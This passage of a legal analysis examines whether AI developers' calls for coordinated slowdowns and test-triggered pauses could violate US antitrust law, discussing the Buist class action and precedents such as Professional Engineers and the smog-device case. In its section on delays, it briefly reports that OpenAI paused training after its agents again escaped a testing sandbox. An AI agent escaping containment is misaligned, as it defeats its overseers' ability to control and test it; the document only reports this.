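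Price-fixing plaintiffs normally allege a secret deal. These plaintiffs allege that the companies made theirs in the open. In Levine's summary, Amodei made the offer on the morning of September 12 by calling for "industry-wide coordination" and for limits on the rate of progress. The plaintiffs stress his remark that coordination would let companies slow down "without sacrificing commercial advantage". They treat the replies as acceptance:

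- Musk shared the proposal within about an hour and wrote "Dario is right."
- Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said that OpenAI would take the first step of the plan. Two days later he said that AI progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be."
- Hassabis called the essay the right path forward and connected it to the industry-wide standards body that he had proposed two months earlier.

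The plaintiffs also allege that the companies were coordinating privately before the essay appeared. They cite a July statement in which executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. They allege that a working group of company representatives had met regularly since July, and they rely on Lehane's confirmation that OpenAI was already working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

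Amodei's request for a waiver is central to the complaint. The plaintiffs respond that no waiver exists, Congress has passed no exemption, and no agency has ordered the companies to slow down. According to Stan, they present the request as proof that the companies understood their conduct as coordination. They then cite Altman's statement that OpenAI need not wait for an exemption, which Lehane confirmed the next day, as proof that the companies went ahead intentionally.

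### Was there a commitment?

The replies are weaker evidence of acceptance than they first appear. Musk endorsed an opinion in three words. Hassabis supported a standards body, a way of setting rules that does not commit Google to any particular speed. Altman made the clearest commitment, but it was to the first step of Amodei's plan, under which a developer lets outside evaluators in. A company can do that alone without delaying its models. Coordination on the rate of progress belongs to the second step, and none of the quoted replies explicitly commits a company to that step.

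The offer was also vague. The letter in *Interstate Circuit* specified a minimum ticket price of 25 cents and no double bills, so the distributors knew how to comply. Amodei asked for limits on the rate of progress without saying what the limits should be. The plaintiffs can correctly reply that an agreement to raise prices is illegal even if the companies have not decided by how much, and that an agreement to go slower should be no different. But the vaguer the alleged agreement, the harder it is to distinguish companies that joined it from companies that merely share a concern.

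The private contacts matter more, because regular meetings between competitors shortly before they all called for slower progress are the kind of additional fact that was missing in *Twombly*. The July acknowledgment of competitive pressure also helps the plaintiffs, because it suggests that slowing down alone would have been against each company's interest. But the July statement was a request to the government, not a promise to a rival, and the working group may have discussed only testing methods or security. Stan observes that the complaint contains no internal documents, minutes or confidential witnesses, so the plaintiffs would need the court's help to find out what the companies said to one another.

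That gives the plaintiffs a reason to want discovery, but *Twombly* requires them to first allege facts that make an agreement plausible. They have a reasonable argument that they have done so for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The case against SpaceXAI is weaker. Accounts of the complaint connect the company to the alleged agreement mainly through Musk's public reply, and do not include it in the July statement or the cooperation that Lehane confirmed.

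The waiver request could support either side. Anyone who asks for permission to hold certain conversations presumably thinks they would be risky without it, but the request also implies that at least some of those conversations had not yet taken place. Altman's statement is similarly ambiguous, because he may have meant only work that OpenAI could do alone. The law generally protects companies that ask the government to change the rules, though a court may still admit the request as evidence of their purpose. The plaintiffs may get more material of this kind, because AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

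The judge can read Amodei's essay in full, so the defendants can point to his statement that pacing does not mean halting training and to the role he gave government. But the full text also contains his call for industry-wide coordination, so it does not clear them.

### Did anyone slow down because of it?

The plaintiffs concede that the alleged agreement has not yet affected any product on sale. According to Levine, they say this is because the companies made the agreement only in September and models take months to develop. But they argue that the agreement has already changed each company's incentives to invest and to release models.

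A claim that companies agreed to slow down does not fail just because none of them did, since the agreement itself can be the violation. But it is harder to prove without the kind of evidence that decided *Interstate Circuit*, because courts find it much easier to infer an agreement when the companies have acted on it.

Some delays did follow, but they had other explanations. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) appeared the day after the plaintiffs sued. A week later, Fortune reported that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time because its agents had again escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment for testing. An escape gives a developer an obvious reason to pause, regardless of what its competitors do. Amodei's November essay also disclosed a delay in training at Anthropic. To use either event as evidence of an agreement,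 the plaintiffs would have to show that the company would have stopped for less time, or not at all, without an understanding with its rivals. Internal messages might show that, but the order of events can't.

The defendants could even cite a critic, Mowshowitz, whose complaint in November was that Anthropic had not stopped racing.

### Antitrust injury and damages

A private plaintiff has to prove "antitrust injury" as well as a violation. Antitrust injury is harm of the type that the antitrust laws were meant to prevent and that comes from whatever makes the conduct illegal. In *Brunswick v. Pueblo Bowl-O-Mat* (1977), owners of bowling alleys complained that a large company had bought failing alleys nearby and kept them open. The Supreme Court held that even if the purchases were illegal, the owners had not suffered antitrust injury, because they had lost money by facing more competition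 than they would have if the alleys had closed.

The *Buist* plaintiffs have described a type of harm that antitrust law recognizes, because customers lose the benefit of competition on quality when rivals agree to improve their products more slowly. The Supreme Court held in *Reiter v. Sonotone* (1979) that consumers who overpay for something they use themselves have suffered an injury to their property and can sue for damages. Subscribers who pay the developers directly also avoid a federal rule that usually prevents indirect buyers from recovering damages.

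They have difficulty showing that the harm has happened because they cannot point to a price increase. They rely instead on what they call a "quality-adjusted overcharge". They argue that developers sell subscriptions on the promise of access to the best models and a stream of improvements, so a subscriber who keeps paying the same monthly price while the improvements slow down gets less for the money.

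To illustrate the theory, suppose a subscription costs $20 a month, and in a competitive market customers would have paid only $18 for the slower version. The overcharge is $2 a month, or $12 over six months, which the court would treble to $36. Few subscribers would notice the loss, but for a class of ten million the total liability would be $360 million.

The $18 is hard to estimate because an economist would have to work out how good the models would have been without the agreement, and then what the difference was worth. The usual methods compare the period before the agreement with the period after it, or compare the accused companies with others that did not take part. Both are difficult in AI, where progress comes in uneven jumps and every developer depends on different hardware, data and research. Internal schedules might be better evidence if they showed that a finished model had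 sat unused. A company could reply that extra testing had made the product more reliable and therefore better.

Since *Bigelow v. RKO* (1946), the Supreme Court has allowed plaintiffs who prove that they suffered some loss to rely on a reasonable estimate of the amount, though not on guesswork, because otherwise a wrongdoer could benefit from making the loss hard to measure. In a class action, the method must also measure harm from the particular violation the plaintiffs allege, under *Comcast v. Behrend* (2013). Someone who uses a chatbot to write emails may lose nothing from a delay that matters a great deal to a programmer. The plaintiffs would therefore do better with a method based on the subscription's market price than with one based on its value to each user.

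The request for an injunction avoids many of these problems. A plaintiff seeking one must show a threatened antitrust injury but does not need to prove past losses. The plaintiffs argue that the continuing agreement poses such a threat and that an injunction should stop it. They would still have to prove that the agreement exists and that the threat is real. Even if they won, a court would be unlikely to order the companies to build models faster. It could forbid them to coordinate their pace, but the plaintiffs accept that each company could still slow down for its own reasons.

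### The defendants' answers and the state of the case

Huamani reported on September 19 that the four companies did not immediately respond when the Associated Press asked for comment. Altman's remark about exemptions suggests that OpenAI saw no legal obstacle to at least some of its safety work, but he made it before the lawsuit.

The likely defenses follow from the gaps in the complaint. The companies can argue that they expressed opinions about public policy, that nobody promised anyone a slower release, and that subscribers have so far received everything they paid for. Google and SpaceXAI can each add that an executive's brief praise does not bind a company to a plan. These arguments would be well suited to a motion to dismiss. If the judge rejected them, the companies would have to hand over records of the working group, which could greatly strengthen the case or fatally weaken it.

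A company whose subscription terms require private arbitration might also try to keep its customers out of court. In a separate case, ChatGPT users accused Microsoft of undermining OpenAI by forcing it to use only Microsoft's cloud computing. Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports that a federal judge in California refused to send the claims to arbitration but dismissed the antitrust claim. That dispute concerned a supplier's deal with its customer, so it offers little guidance on whether four rivals agreed to slow down.

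According to Levine, the plaintiffs had served all four defendants by October 3, and none had responded to the complaint. OpenAI's response was due on October 14 and the others' on October 15. The court had not certified a class. No ruling on the merits or on a motion to dismiss had been reported by December 5, 2026. The court had scheduled the first case conference for December 23 before Magistrate Judge Nathanael Cousins, who can decide the case only if all parties consent.

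## Would an agreed pause be illegal outright?

If the *Buist* plaintiffs obtained minutes of the working group's meetings showing that the companies promised one another to delay their next models, the plaintiffs would have proved an agreement. The judge would then have to decide which test to apply to it. The companies could try to justify the delay only under the rule of reason.

### The case for the per se rule

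If four companies that would have released new models in March agree to wait until September, their customers have fewer products to choose from for six months. The agreement is, in form, an output restriction, and Felstead concludes in the June article on Anthropic's offer that a court that saw it as one would hold it illegal per se.

The main authority is *NCAA v. Board of Regents*, in which the U.S. Supreme Court grouped output limits with price fixing. The Court also considered it well settled that "good motives will not validate an otherwise anticompetitive practice", which answers the argument AI developers would probably make that they acted to protect the public. The Court said that the NCAA's nonprofit status had not affected its choice of test, which answers a similar argument Anthropic might make as a public benefit corporation, which has to consider the public's interests as well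 as its shareholders'.

The companies might also argue that AI is too new for judges to condemn anything in it without a close look. The Court accepted that inexperience with a practice is a reason for caution, but said that horizontal limits on price and output are generally suspect enough for the per se rule "without inquiry into the special characteristics of a particular industry". It cited a 1982 case about Arizona doctors who had agreed on maximum fees. In that case, it had rejected the argument that judges knew too little about competition in health care.

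The *Buist* plaintiffs describe the harm similarly. In a passage Huamani quotes, they object to an agreement that progress should be "slower than competition would otherwise produce". If a court accepted that the slower pace is itself an output restriction, the plaintiffs would not need to measure its effects to prove a violation, though they would still need to estimate them to recover damages.

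### The case against it

In the NCAA case, the Court repeated an earlier formula that reserves the per se rule for practices that, on their face, nearly always reduce competition and output. A pause that depends on a test result may not fit that description, since it restricts nothing unless a model fails. A pause in training is also an unusual output restriction, because the companies keep selling their existing models and hold back research that might or might not have produced a better one. This second argument is much weaker when the pause holds back a finished model.

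The novelty of AI is unlikely to help developers much. In its brief in the NCAA case, the Justice Department opposed per se treatment partly because courts had little experience with the kind of television arrangement at issue. The Court also declined to apply the per se rule, but it expressly declined to rely on that reason. Felstead's longer paper nevertheless cites the case when it lists judicial inexperience among the grounds on which courts may avoid the per se rule, and so makes the opinion sound more favorable to developers than it is. Developers would do better to argue that a pause triggered by a safety test is a new kind of agreement than to argue that AI is a new kind of industry.

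They could also point out that the Court applied the rule of reason to the NCAA's restraints even though they limited both price and output. But the Court did so because there would be no games unless rival teams cooperated, and that reason does not cover AI developers, who can each make a product alone. In *Requiem for a Lightweight*, Meese (2022) describes the holding as an exemption from per se condemnation for sports leagues' restraints.

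The NCAA also lost. It had argued that its television plan protected attendance at games and kept teams evenly matched. The trial court found no good evidence that television reduced attendance, and thought the NCAA's rules on recruitment and amateur status might keep teams balanced without the plan. Even if AI developers persuaded a court to use the rule of reason, they would still need a justification that antitrust law accepts, and public safety is probably not one.

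The developers' best argument is that the delay is an ancillary restraint, a limit on competition reasonably necessary to a wider, legitimate joint project. Lawyers call a restraint without such a project "naked". In *Polk Bros. v. Forest City* (1985), an appliance retailer and a seller of building materials built a shared store, and each promised not to sell the other's main products there. Without the promise, either might have hesitated to invest in a building that would bring customers to a rival. A federal appeals court refused to condemn the promise per se. Judge Frank Easterbrook wrote, in a line Felstead quotes, that the rule of reason is the norm when "cooperation contributes to productivity through integration of efforts".

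Under the guidelines that the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew in 2024, an ancillary agreement had to be "reasonably related" to the joint project and "reasonably necessary to achieve its procompetitive benefits". The doctrine comes from the courts, so the withdrawal did not abolish it.

Suppose two developers test each other's unreleased models for six weeks, and each promises not to release its model until the tests are finished. The promise serves the project, because a warning is much less useful once the dangerous model is on sale. If the companies wait another four months after the tests end, the project no longer explains the delay. A plaintiff could challenge even the six weeks, because OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety evaluations on each other's public models in 2025, which shows that rivals can test together without postponing a release. The developers could reply that testing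 after release finds the danger too late. Felstead also regards the exercise's reliance on public models as a possible shortcoming.

If AI developers agreed to hold back models for six months without any joint testing or research, the agreement would not be ancillary to a joint project. A court would probably find it illegal per se, or apply quick-look review and expect the companies to justify it at the outset.

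### The car makers and the smog devices

The closest American precedent on slowing a technology concerns air pollution. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association under Section 1. According to Judge Anderson's summary of the complaint in *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association* (1981), the government alleged that the companies had agreed since at least 1953 not to compete in developing pollution controls. It also alleged that they had agreed to install the equipment only on a uniform date, had then agreed three times to postpone it, and had agreed to limit publicity about their research.

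One of the devices was a simple one that fed unburned gasoline from the crankcase back into the engine. It cost the buyer $5 to $10, according to Time magazine's report on the suit. The companies put it on all cars from the 1963 models onward, but the government said they could have done so a year earlier and had agreed to wait. Federal officials had encouraged the car makers to work together on pollution, but the Justice Department still sued them. Chrysler complained that the charges would "inevitably inhibit" the joint work the government said it wanted. AI developers now make much the same complaint about antitrust law.

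The cooperation began with a patent-sharing agreement in 1955. Judge Real (1973) found in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* that the companies exchanged technical data under the agreement, and that none could announce a new device without the others' consent. A shared safety program among AI developers could change in the same way if the participants began to expect a say in when each model came out.

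No court decided whether the car makers had broken the law. A grand jury investigated for eighteen months and was dismissed without indicting anyone. After eight months of negotiation, the companies settled the civil case in October 1969 by accepting a consent decree, a settlement that a court enforces as an order. The decree contained no findings and no admission of guilt. The *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, a later version of the decree, still forbade the companies to agree to delay the devices or to "restrain individual decisions as to installation dates".

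A consent decree binds the parties but does not establish that their conduct was illegal, so a judge deciding an AI case would not have to follow this one. Private plaintiffs can use a judgment the government wins at trial as initial proof of the violation in their own damages suits, but they cannot use a consent decree reached before any testimony in this way. States, cities and other claimants therefore tried to block the car makers' settlement or add an admission of liability to it. In *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1969), the same California court approved the settlement without an admission, noting that the companies would not have settled if they had to make one.

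Twenty-two states, along with cities, counties and individuals, then brought their own suits against the car makers. They eventually asked the court to order the companies to fit pollution controls to cars already on the road. Real assumed for the sake of argument that the companies had agreed to delay the devices, but still dismissed the cases because the remedy would have cleaned the air without restoring competition. On appeal, Judge Duniway upheld the dismissal on similar grounds in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1976), and he also did not decide whether the delay was illegal. The *Buist* plaintiffs avoid this problem because they complain of lost competition between products they pay for.

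In the smog case, the Justice Department treated an agreed date for introducing a technology as a violation of Section 1. The case is otherwise of limited use here because the car makers allegedly held back a device that made their product less harmful, while AI developers would hold back the product because it might be harmful. A court might consider that difference under the rule of reason, but the per se rule would not allow it to. No American court has ruled on the point, although the European Commission found an infringement in a later case about car emissions.

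### A pause that depends on a test

Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* (2023) avoids a fixed date by making each pause depend on evidence of danger. As Felstead summarizes it, the scheme works as follows:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and fine-tuning it. The developer also stops developing and deploying similar models, and does not publish related research.
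3. Other developers receive notice that someone has found a model with dangerous capabilities.
4. They stop developing and deploying similar models, and also withhold related research.
5. The dangerous capabilities are investigated, and developers put adequate precautions in place.
6. Developers resume work only when they reach certain safety thresholds.

A company can test its own model, stop work on it and investigate the problem without any agreement with a rival. The antitrust problem comes mainly from step four, in which companies stop work on models that have not failed a test. The size of the pause then depends on what counts as a "similar" model. It may be small if the word covers only models with the same dangerous skill, but one failure could halt work on all frontier models if it covers every model of about the same general ability.

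The rule against publishing research has a good safety reason, since others might learn from a paper how to reproduce the danger. But the Justice Department also objected to the car makers' agreement to limit publicity about their research, and a plaintiff could compare the two. The terms for resuming also need care, because a developer that resumes when its own safeguards are ready has more control over its output than one that must wait until every developer is ready.

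### One failed test, four legal arrangements

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, which differ in what obliges the developers to stop. To compare them, suppose company A's new model fails a test because it gives a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. A stops work on it, and companies B, C and D stop training similar models, though none of those has failed.

In the voluntary version, the developers have made no commitments, but the public expects them to pause. A publishes the result, and journalists and customers ask the other three what they will do. B runs the test on its own model and stops because it dislikes the result. C stops because its insurer is worried, and D because continuing would look reckless. Felstead sees little antitrust concern here, provided that each decision is truly voluntary and there is no implied agreement. That condition would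 be harder to meet if all four had publicly endorsed the scheme beforehand and then followed it exactly. As in *Interstate Circuit*, a plaintiff could argue that they had accepted a common invitation by acting on it.

In the second version, the four companies sign a contract. They agree to pay a third party to test their models, to notify one another of failures, and to pause when a failure occurs. When A's model fails, B has to stop even if its own model is safe and its customers are waiting. Felstead rates the risk of per se treatment as considerable. The plaintiffs could easily prove the agreement by attaching the contract to the complaint. The companies would have to argue that the pause is conditional and that it is ancillary to joint testing. The second argument is vulnerable because the contract could provide for all of the testing without requiring B to stop when A fails.

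In a shared-auditor arrangement, each company signs its own contract with the same outside evaluator. If another developer's model fails, the auditor tells B, C and D, and each stops because its contract requires it. Felstead considers this "more defensible" than a direct agreement. In the longer paper, the argument for the rule of reason relies on an analogy with industries where competitors must coordinate to have a viable product.

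The analogy is not very convincing. The companies might say that their joint product is a safety certificate, which no developer could credibly issue to itself. But B can earn a certificate by passing the test, and making B stop because A failed gives customers no further information about B's model. The separate contracts may not help much either. If B signed only because it knew that A, C and D were signing the same terms, a court could infer an agreement among all four, as the appeals court did with the toy manufacturers that dealt separately with Toys "R" Us.

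The separate contracts would be easier to defend if the auditor could stop only the company whose model failed. If A's model failed, A would have to stop, while B, C and D would learn of the danger and decide for themselves whether to stop. But the pause would then no longer be coordinated.

In the final version, a statute or regulation requires B, C and D to stop when they receive notice of A's failure. Obeying it would not violate antitrust law, but the rule would protect only the conduct it required. If it imposed a 30-day halt and the four companies privately agreed on 90 days, they would have to defend the extra 60 days like any other agreement.

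Felstead ranks four designs from safest to riskiest: a legal requirement, voluntary pausing, a shared auditor and a direct agreement. The ranking is a lawyer's estimate, since no US court has ruled on any of these designs for AI.

### Why an effective pause is easy to prove

The safest arrangement that developers can make without new law is also the least dependable. In the earlier example based on Anthropic's offer, a developer that prefers to wait if its single rival also waits should do so when the chance that the rival will wait is above one half. Now suppose that developer A has three rivals, B, C and D, that they decide independently, and that a single defector would spoil the pause. If each rival is 70% likely to stop, the chance that all three do is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, so A should release. Even if each is 80% likely to stop, the chance is 51%, barely enough for A to wait.

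Developers can raise these odds by making binding commitments, notifying one another of failures, verifying that work has stopped, and penalizing violators. Felstead points out that the same features prove that an agreement exists and what its terms are. A commitment is the "meeting of the minds" that prosecutors look for. Notices create a dated record of competitors telling one another when to stop. If inspectors check the data centers of all four companies, their reports will show who was keeping the agreement and when. Penalties may be the most damaging evidence in court, because they suggest that a company would have released its model if it had been free to choose.

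A looser arrangement is harder to prove but does less for safety. If B, C and D promise only to "take A's result seriously", a plaintiff has little evidence of an agreement, and A has little to rely on when it decides whether to wait.

Detailed rules could still help the companies if a court applied the rule of reason, because proof of an agreement does not settle whether it is reasonable. Inspection records might show that the companies stopped only the dangerous work and restarted as soon as they had fixed the problem. A written trigger for the pause would make it harder to accuse them of using safety as an excuse to protect their profits. This evidence would not save them under the per se rule, so a company that documents its pause carefully takes the risk that the court will apply that rule.

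### A common test without a common timetable

Developers could avoid much of this risk by agreeing on how to test their models while each decides separately what to do about the results. The smog settlement made a similar distinction. For its first ten years, the decree barred the car makers from exchanging confidential technical information about pollution controls. The government's theory, as Anderson describes it, was that a company that knew its rivals' progress could slow its own research to match the industry "laggard". But the decree let the companies share basic research and methods for testing the controls, and exchange results from advanced prototypes if they did so only for testing.

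The 1982 version of the decree no longer contained the general ban on exchanging technical information, and it expressly allowed lawful joint research, but it kept the ban on agreed delays. These terms suggest that enforcers can accept a good deal of technical cooperation while still objecting to agreed dates, although a settlement does not set a rule for other industries.

In the example, the four companies would adopt the same biological weapons test and publish their results. A's model fails, so A stops. B, C and D test their own models, and each decides whether to continue. No company's output depends on a promise to another, so there is little basis for applying the per se rule. Courts would normally assess the shared standard itself under the rule of reason.

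The analysis changes if the companies also promise not to release a model that fails, because they have then agreed to limit output. But each is held back only by its own result and can release its model as soon as it fixes the problem. That resembles an ordinary product standard more than a cartel, and the argument for the rule of reason is much stronger than it is for a pause that one company's failure imposes on everyone. However, if the companies set a pass mark that they know no model can meet for a year, they have agreed to a one-year pause. If only the market leader can meet it, the standard may serve mainly to keep competitors out.

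A minimum testing period is also riskier than it looks, because companies that agree to one are limiting how they compete on speed, even if they set no common release date. Suppose three developers would have tested their next models for 10, 20 and 45 days, and they agree to test for at least 30. The agreement delays the first model by 20 days and the second by 10, but does not affect the third. The companies could defend the rule more easily if the tests really take 30 days than if they picked the number to slow everyone down. A standard that specifies the tests and lets each company finish them as fast as it can avoids this problem.

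A common test may produce something close to a coordinated pause. If the four models are similar, B, C and D will probably fail too, and each will have its own reason to stop. The test helps least when A fails and B passes, because B can then release its model and take A's customers while A is still investigating. If A knew this might happen, it would have a reason to test less thoroughly. B could remove that reason by promising to wait for A, but the promise would restrict B's output and bring back the risk of per se treatment.

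## Can preventing harm justify an agreement not to compete?

If a court did not apply the per se rule to a pause, the developers could try to justify it. Their real reason would be that continuing development might hurt people. The Supreme Court has rejected similar reasons from engineers, dentists and lawyers who had agreed to limit competition among themselves.

### The engineers' ban on competitive bidding

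The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society had 69,000 members, including about 12,000 consulting engineers, who designed projects such as bridges, airports and factories. In 1964 it adopted an ethics rule against competitive bidding, which barred engineers from giving clients any figure that would let them compare prices before choosing an engineer. If the client insisted, the engineer had to withdraw. Clients were supposed to choose an engineer based on background and reputation, then negotiate a fee. If they could not agree on one, the client could start again with another engineer.

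When the Justice Department sued in 1972, the society admitted the essential facts but defended the rule on grounds of safety. It argued that designing an efficient structure is difficult and expensive, and that engineers who had to bid against one another would offer the lowest price they could and then skimp on the design. It said this would leave clients with costlier buildings and endanger the public. Askell and colleagues' account of the race among AI developers has the same logic, since in both cases competition rewards whoever spends least on care.

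The trial court made detailed findings about the profession, but none about whether bidding had ever led to a dangerous building, because it thought the answer could not matter. The Supreme Court took the case to decide whether the trial court should have examined that question, and held that it did not need to. The society therefore lost without any court deciding whether it was right about safety.

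Justice John Paul Stevens explained for the U.S. Supreme Court that the rule of reason, despite its name, considers only a restraint's effect on competition, not every reasonable argument for it. The society's defense helped the government, because the ban could protect quality only by keeping fees up. Congress had decided when it passed the Sherman Act that competition would produce better goods and services as well as lower prices, so Stevens called the safety defense a "frontal assault" on the act's basic policy. He accepted that there might be occasional exceptions, but wrote that the statute "precludes inquiry into the question whether competition is good or bad".

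The Court also refused to make an exception for dangerous products. Cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can all cause serious harm if they are badly made, so such an exception would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute". An industry that considers itself unsuited to competition has to ask Congress for an exemption, as farm cooperatives and insurers had done.

The decision left individual buyers and sellers free to put safety first. A client could ignore price, and an engineer could refuse to quote one before understanding the job. Congress had told federal agencies to choose engineers by a method much like the society's. But the Court said that a buyer's decision about its own purchases does not entitle sellers to impose the same decision on everyone else. Likewise, a hospital may refuse to buy any AI model tested for less than six months, but developers may not agree with one another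 to make all their customers wait that long.

Justice Harry Blackmun, joined by Justice William Rehnquist, agreed that the society should lose but disliked the breadth of the majority's reasoning. He would have left open whether the rule of reason could ever count "benefits other than increased competition" when a profession regulates itself. He worried that the majority's approach might condemn useful rules, such as minimum standards of competence for doctors. He still thought the engineers' ban was far too broad to survive, because it forbade price comparisons even when a client had given every engineer full details of the project.

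### Dentists, defense lawyers and college athletes

In the 1970s, American dental insurers began paying only for the cheapest adequate treatment, and asked dentists for x-rays to check what a patient needed. A group of fewer than 100 Indiana dentists formed a federation whose members agreed not to send them. The dentists said that an insurer relying on x-rays alone might refuse to pay for treatment a patient needed. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument, which it read as a claim that informed customers would make "unwise and even dangerous choices". The dentists lost even though the Court applied the rule of reason rather than the stricter per se rule.

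The opinion leaves a small opening. After rejecting the defense as a matter of law, the Court added that the dentists' evidence would be insufficient even if concern for patients could justify such an agreement "under some circumstances". The dentists had offered only expert opinion, which the FTC's experts disputed, and had not identified a single patient harmed by the insurers' decisions. In its reply brief for the FTC, the Justice Department had said the Court did not need to decide how to treat claims about the quality of care, because the dentists had no facts to support theirs. A developer with strong test results could try to use this opening, but it would be relying on something the Court had only assumed for the sake of argument.

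The dentists also claimed that the insurers' use of x-rays broke state law. The Court replied that competitors may not collude to stop a practice merely because it may be illegal. AI developers therefore could not defend a joint pause by saying that one of them would otherwise have broken a safety statute.

The U.S. Supreme Court gave good results even less weight in *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990). About 100 private lawyers did most of the court-appointed criminal defense work in Washington, D.C., for $30 an hour in court and $20 outside it. In September 1983 about 90% of them refused new cases until the city paid more. Within two weeks the city council raised the rate to $35. The Court was willing to assume that the old fees were unreasonably low, that poor defendants got better lawyers because of the raise, and that the city would not have acted without the boycott.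 "These assumptions do not control the case," Stevens wrote, and the Court held the boycott illegal per se.

This case matters to developers who might agree to stop work until Congress passes a safety law. Competitors may campaign together for a law, even one that would restrict competition. The defense lawyers also wanted legislation, but the Court did not protect their boycott because they restrained trade to get it. Developers may therefore lobby jointly for a compulsory pause, but they may not jointly stop work to pressure Congress. The Court has protected a political boycott by civil rights campaigners, and it distinguished the lawyers' boycott because the lawyers sought higher pay for themselves. Developers could say that a pause would cost them money. A plaintiff would answer with Amodei's statement that coordination would let companies slow down without losing commercial advantage.

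The U.S. Supreme Court's *National Collegiate Athletic Association v. Alston* (2021) confirmed that the older cases still hold. College athletes had challenged NCAA limits on education-related benefits, such as graduate scholarships. The NCAA asked for lenient treatment because its members exist to educate students. The Court unanimously refused. It had never exempted a restraint for serving "uniquely important social objectives", a phrase quoted in the law firm Faegre Drinker's summary, *Supreme Court Decides National Collegiate Athletic Association v. Alston*. SCOTUSblog reported that Justice Neil Gorsuch ended the opinion by calling the national debate about amateur sport important but not the Court's to resolve.

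The lower courts partly accepted one of the NCAA's arguments. They agreed that some fans value the difference between college and professional sport, and they left in place the limits on pay unrelated to education. The athletes did not challenge those limits again in the Supreme Court. A widely held value can therefore count under the rule of reason if it affects what customers choose to buy.

### Harm to people outside the market

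Felstead suggests that frontier AI may be different in kind because its worst risks are catastrophic, widely spread, and fall mostly on people who neither buy nor sell it. A court might therefore be more lenient toward a pause that depends on test results and has outside monitoring.

Stevens reasoned that sellers will offer safer products if buyers can choose among them. That makes sense when the buyer bears the risk, as with a client whose own building might fall down. But someone who pays $20 a month for a chatbot has little reason to pay more to protect a stranger from a biological weapon. In the dentists' case, the insurers were not the patients, so the Court explained that they would still care about patients because they competed for their business. AI developers do not have that reason to care about bystanders, since they do not compete for bystanders' business.

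In *Professional Engineers*, the Court knew that a falling bridge also kills people who never hired an engineer. It mentioned harm to "the public at large" when it refused to make an exception for dangerous products. It also barred courts from asking whether competition is harmful, even where competition does make things worse. Harm to bystanders is therefore a good reason for Congress to act, but a trial judge who follows the decision could not accept it as a defense.

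### A catastrophe that ends the market

Developers could also try to argue that an agreement that prevented an AI catastrophe would be procompetitive in the long run, because if a catastrophe destroyed the economy, there would be no competition left to protect.

*Professional Engineers* gives this idea a little support. Stevens discussed *Mitchel v. Reynolds*, an English case from 1711 in which the seller of a bakery had promised not to compete with the buyer. The promise reduced competition for a while, but people would find it hard to sell a business without such promises, so the long-term benefit outweighed the temporary loss. A developer could make the same argument for a six-month pause. If the pause cost customers $5 billion and a catastrophe would wipe out $5 trillion in future trade, the pause would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.1 percentage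 points.

A court would struggle to decide whether the true risk was one in a hundred or one in a million. Much of the evidence would be expert opinion, and the dentists lost on conflicting expert opinion about something as familiar as an x-ray. A failed test would be better evidence, but it would mainly support stopping the model that failed.

The legal obstacles are just as serious. The baker's promise was part of the sale of a business, whereas a bare agreement to pause is not part of any larger transaction. Since the railroads in the 1890s, industries have also argued that unrestrained competition would ruin them, and Stevens treated the question as settled against them. Developers could reply that some companies survive a price war, while a catastrophe might leave no survivors. That is a real difference, and neither the engineers nor the railroads could have relied on it. But a judge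 would probably see the argument as the engineers' safety defense restated in economic terms, and only the Supreme Court or Congress could change the rule against that defense.

### Safety as something customers want

Courts count better products as a benefit under the rule of reason, and *Professional Engineers* lists safety, quality and durability among the things sellers compete on. If an agreement makes AI products safer in a way that leads customers to buy more of them, the developers have an ordinary competitive justification for it.

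This argument works well for shared tests. A hospital that cannot tell a safe model from an unsafe one may buy neither. If four developers adopt the same test and publish their results, the hospital can compare the models and may decide to buy one. Publishing the results gives customers information they want, whereas the engineers and the dentists lost their cases for withholding such information.

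This argument is much weaker for a pause, which takes products away and gives customers no new information about the ones that remain. The developers might say that an accident at one company would frighten customers away from all of them, so each has too little reason to be careful. They would need evidence of this, such as sales lost across the industry after an earlier incident. A plaintiff could reply that a careful developer is free to advertise its care and charge for it. If customers will not pay for that care, the developers are deciding for them what they need, which the Court told the dentists they could not do. Under *Alston*, companies cannot make a restraint lawful by calling it a feature of the product, so marketing the AI as "responsibly paced" would not help.

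The argument is also risky to rely on when an agreement limits price competition to pay for safety. Felstead imagines two developers that promise not to undercut each other so that both can afford safety research, and warns that a court could treat this as price fixing and hold it illegal per se. The developers' justification would be very close to the one the engineers gave.

Developers with a good justification could still lose at the third step of the rule of reason if publishing test results or a warning would protect customers nearly as well as their agreement. Under *Alston*, they do not have to choose the least restrictive measure available, but the NCAA lost that case because its rules were "patently and inexplicably stricter than is necessary".

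### Safety rules that courts have upheld

In a footnote to *Professional Engineers*, the Court noted that judges had upheld some marketing restraints related to product safety, provided they had no anticompetitive effect and were reasonably ancillary to the seller's aim of protecting the public or avoiding liability. The footnote cites *Tripoli v. Wella* (1970), in which a company that made hair products for professional use had tried to stop a wholesaler from selling them to the public. This was a vertical restraint on the company's own goods. An AI developer could similarly require a cloud company that resells its model to screen customers, but the case is of little use for judging agreements among rivals.

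*Neeld v. National Hockey League* (1979) is more useful, because it involved a rule that competing teams had agreed on. The league barred players with sight in only one eye. Greg Neeld, who had lost an eye playing junior hockey, argued that this was an illegal boycott. The Ninth Circuit ruled for the league without a trial. It found that the rule's main purpose was to keep Neeld and the other players safe, and that any effect on competition was minimal. The decision came a year after *Professional Engineers* and binds the judge in *Buist*.

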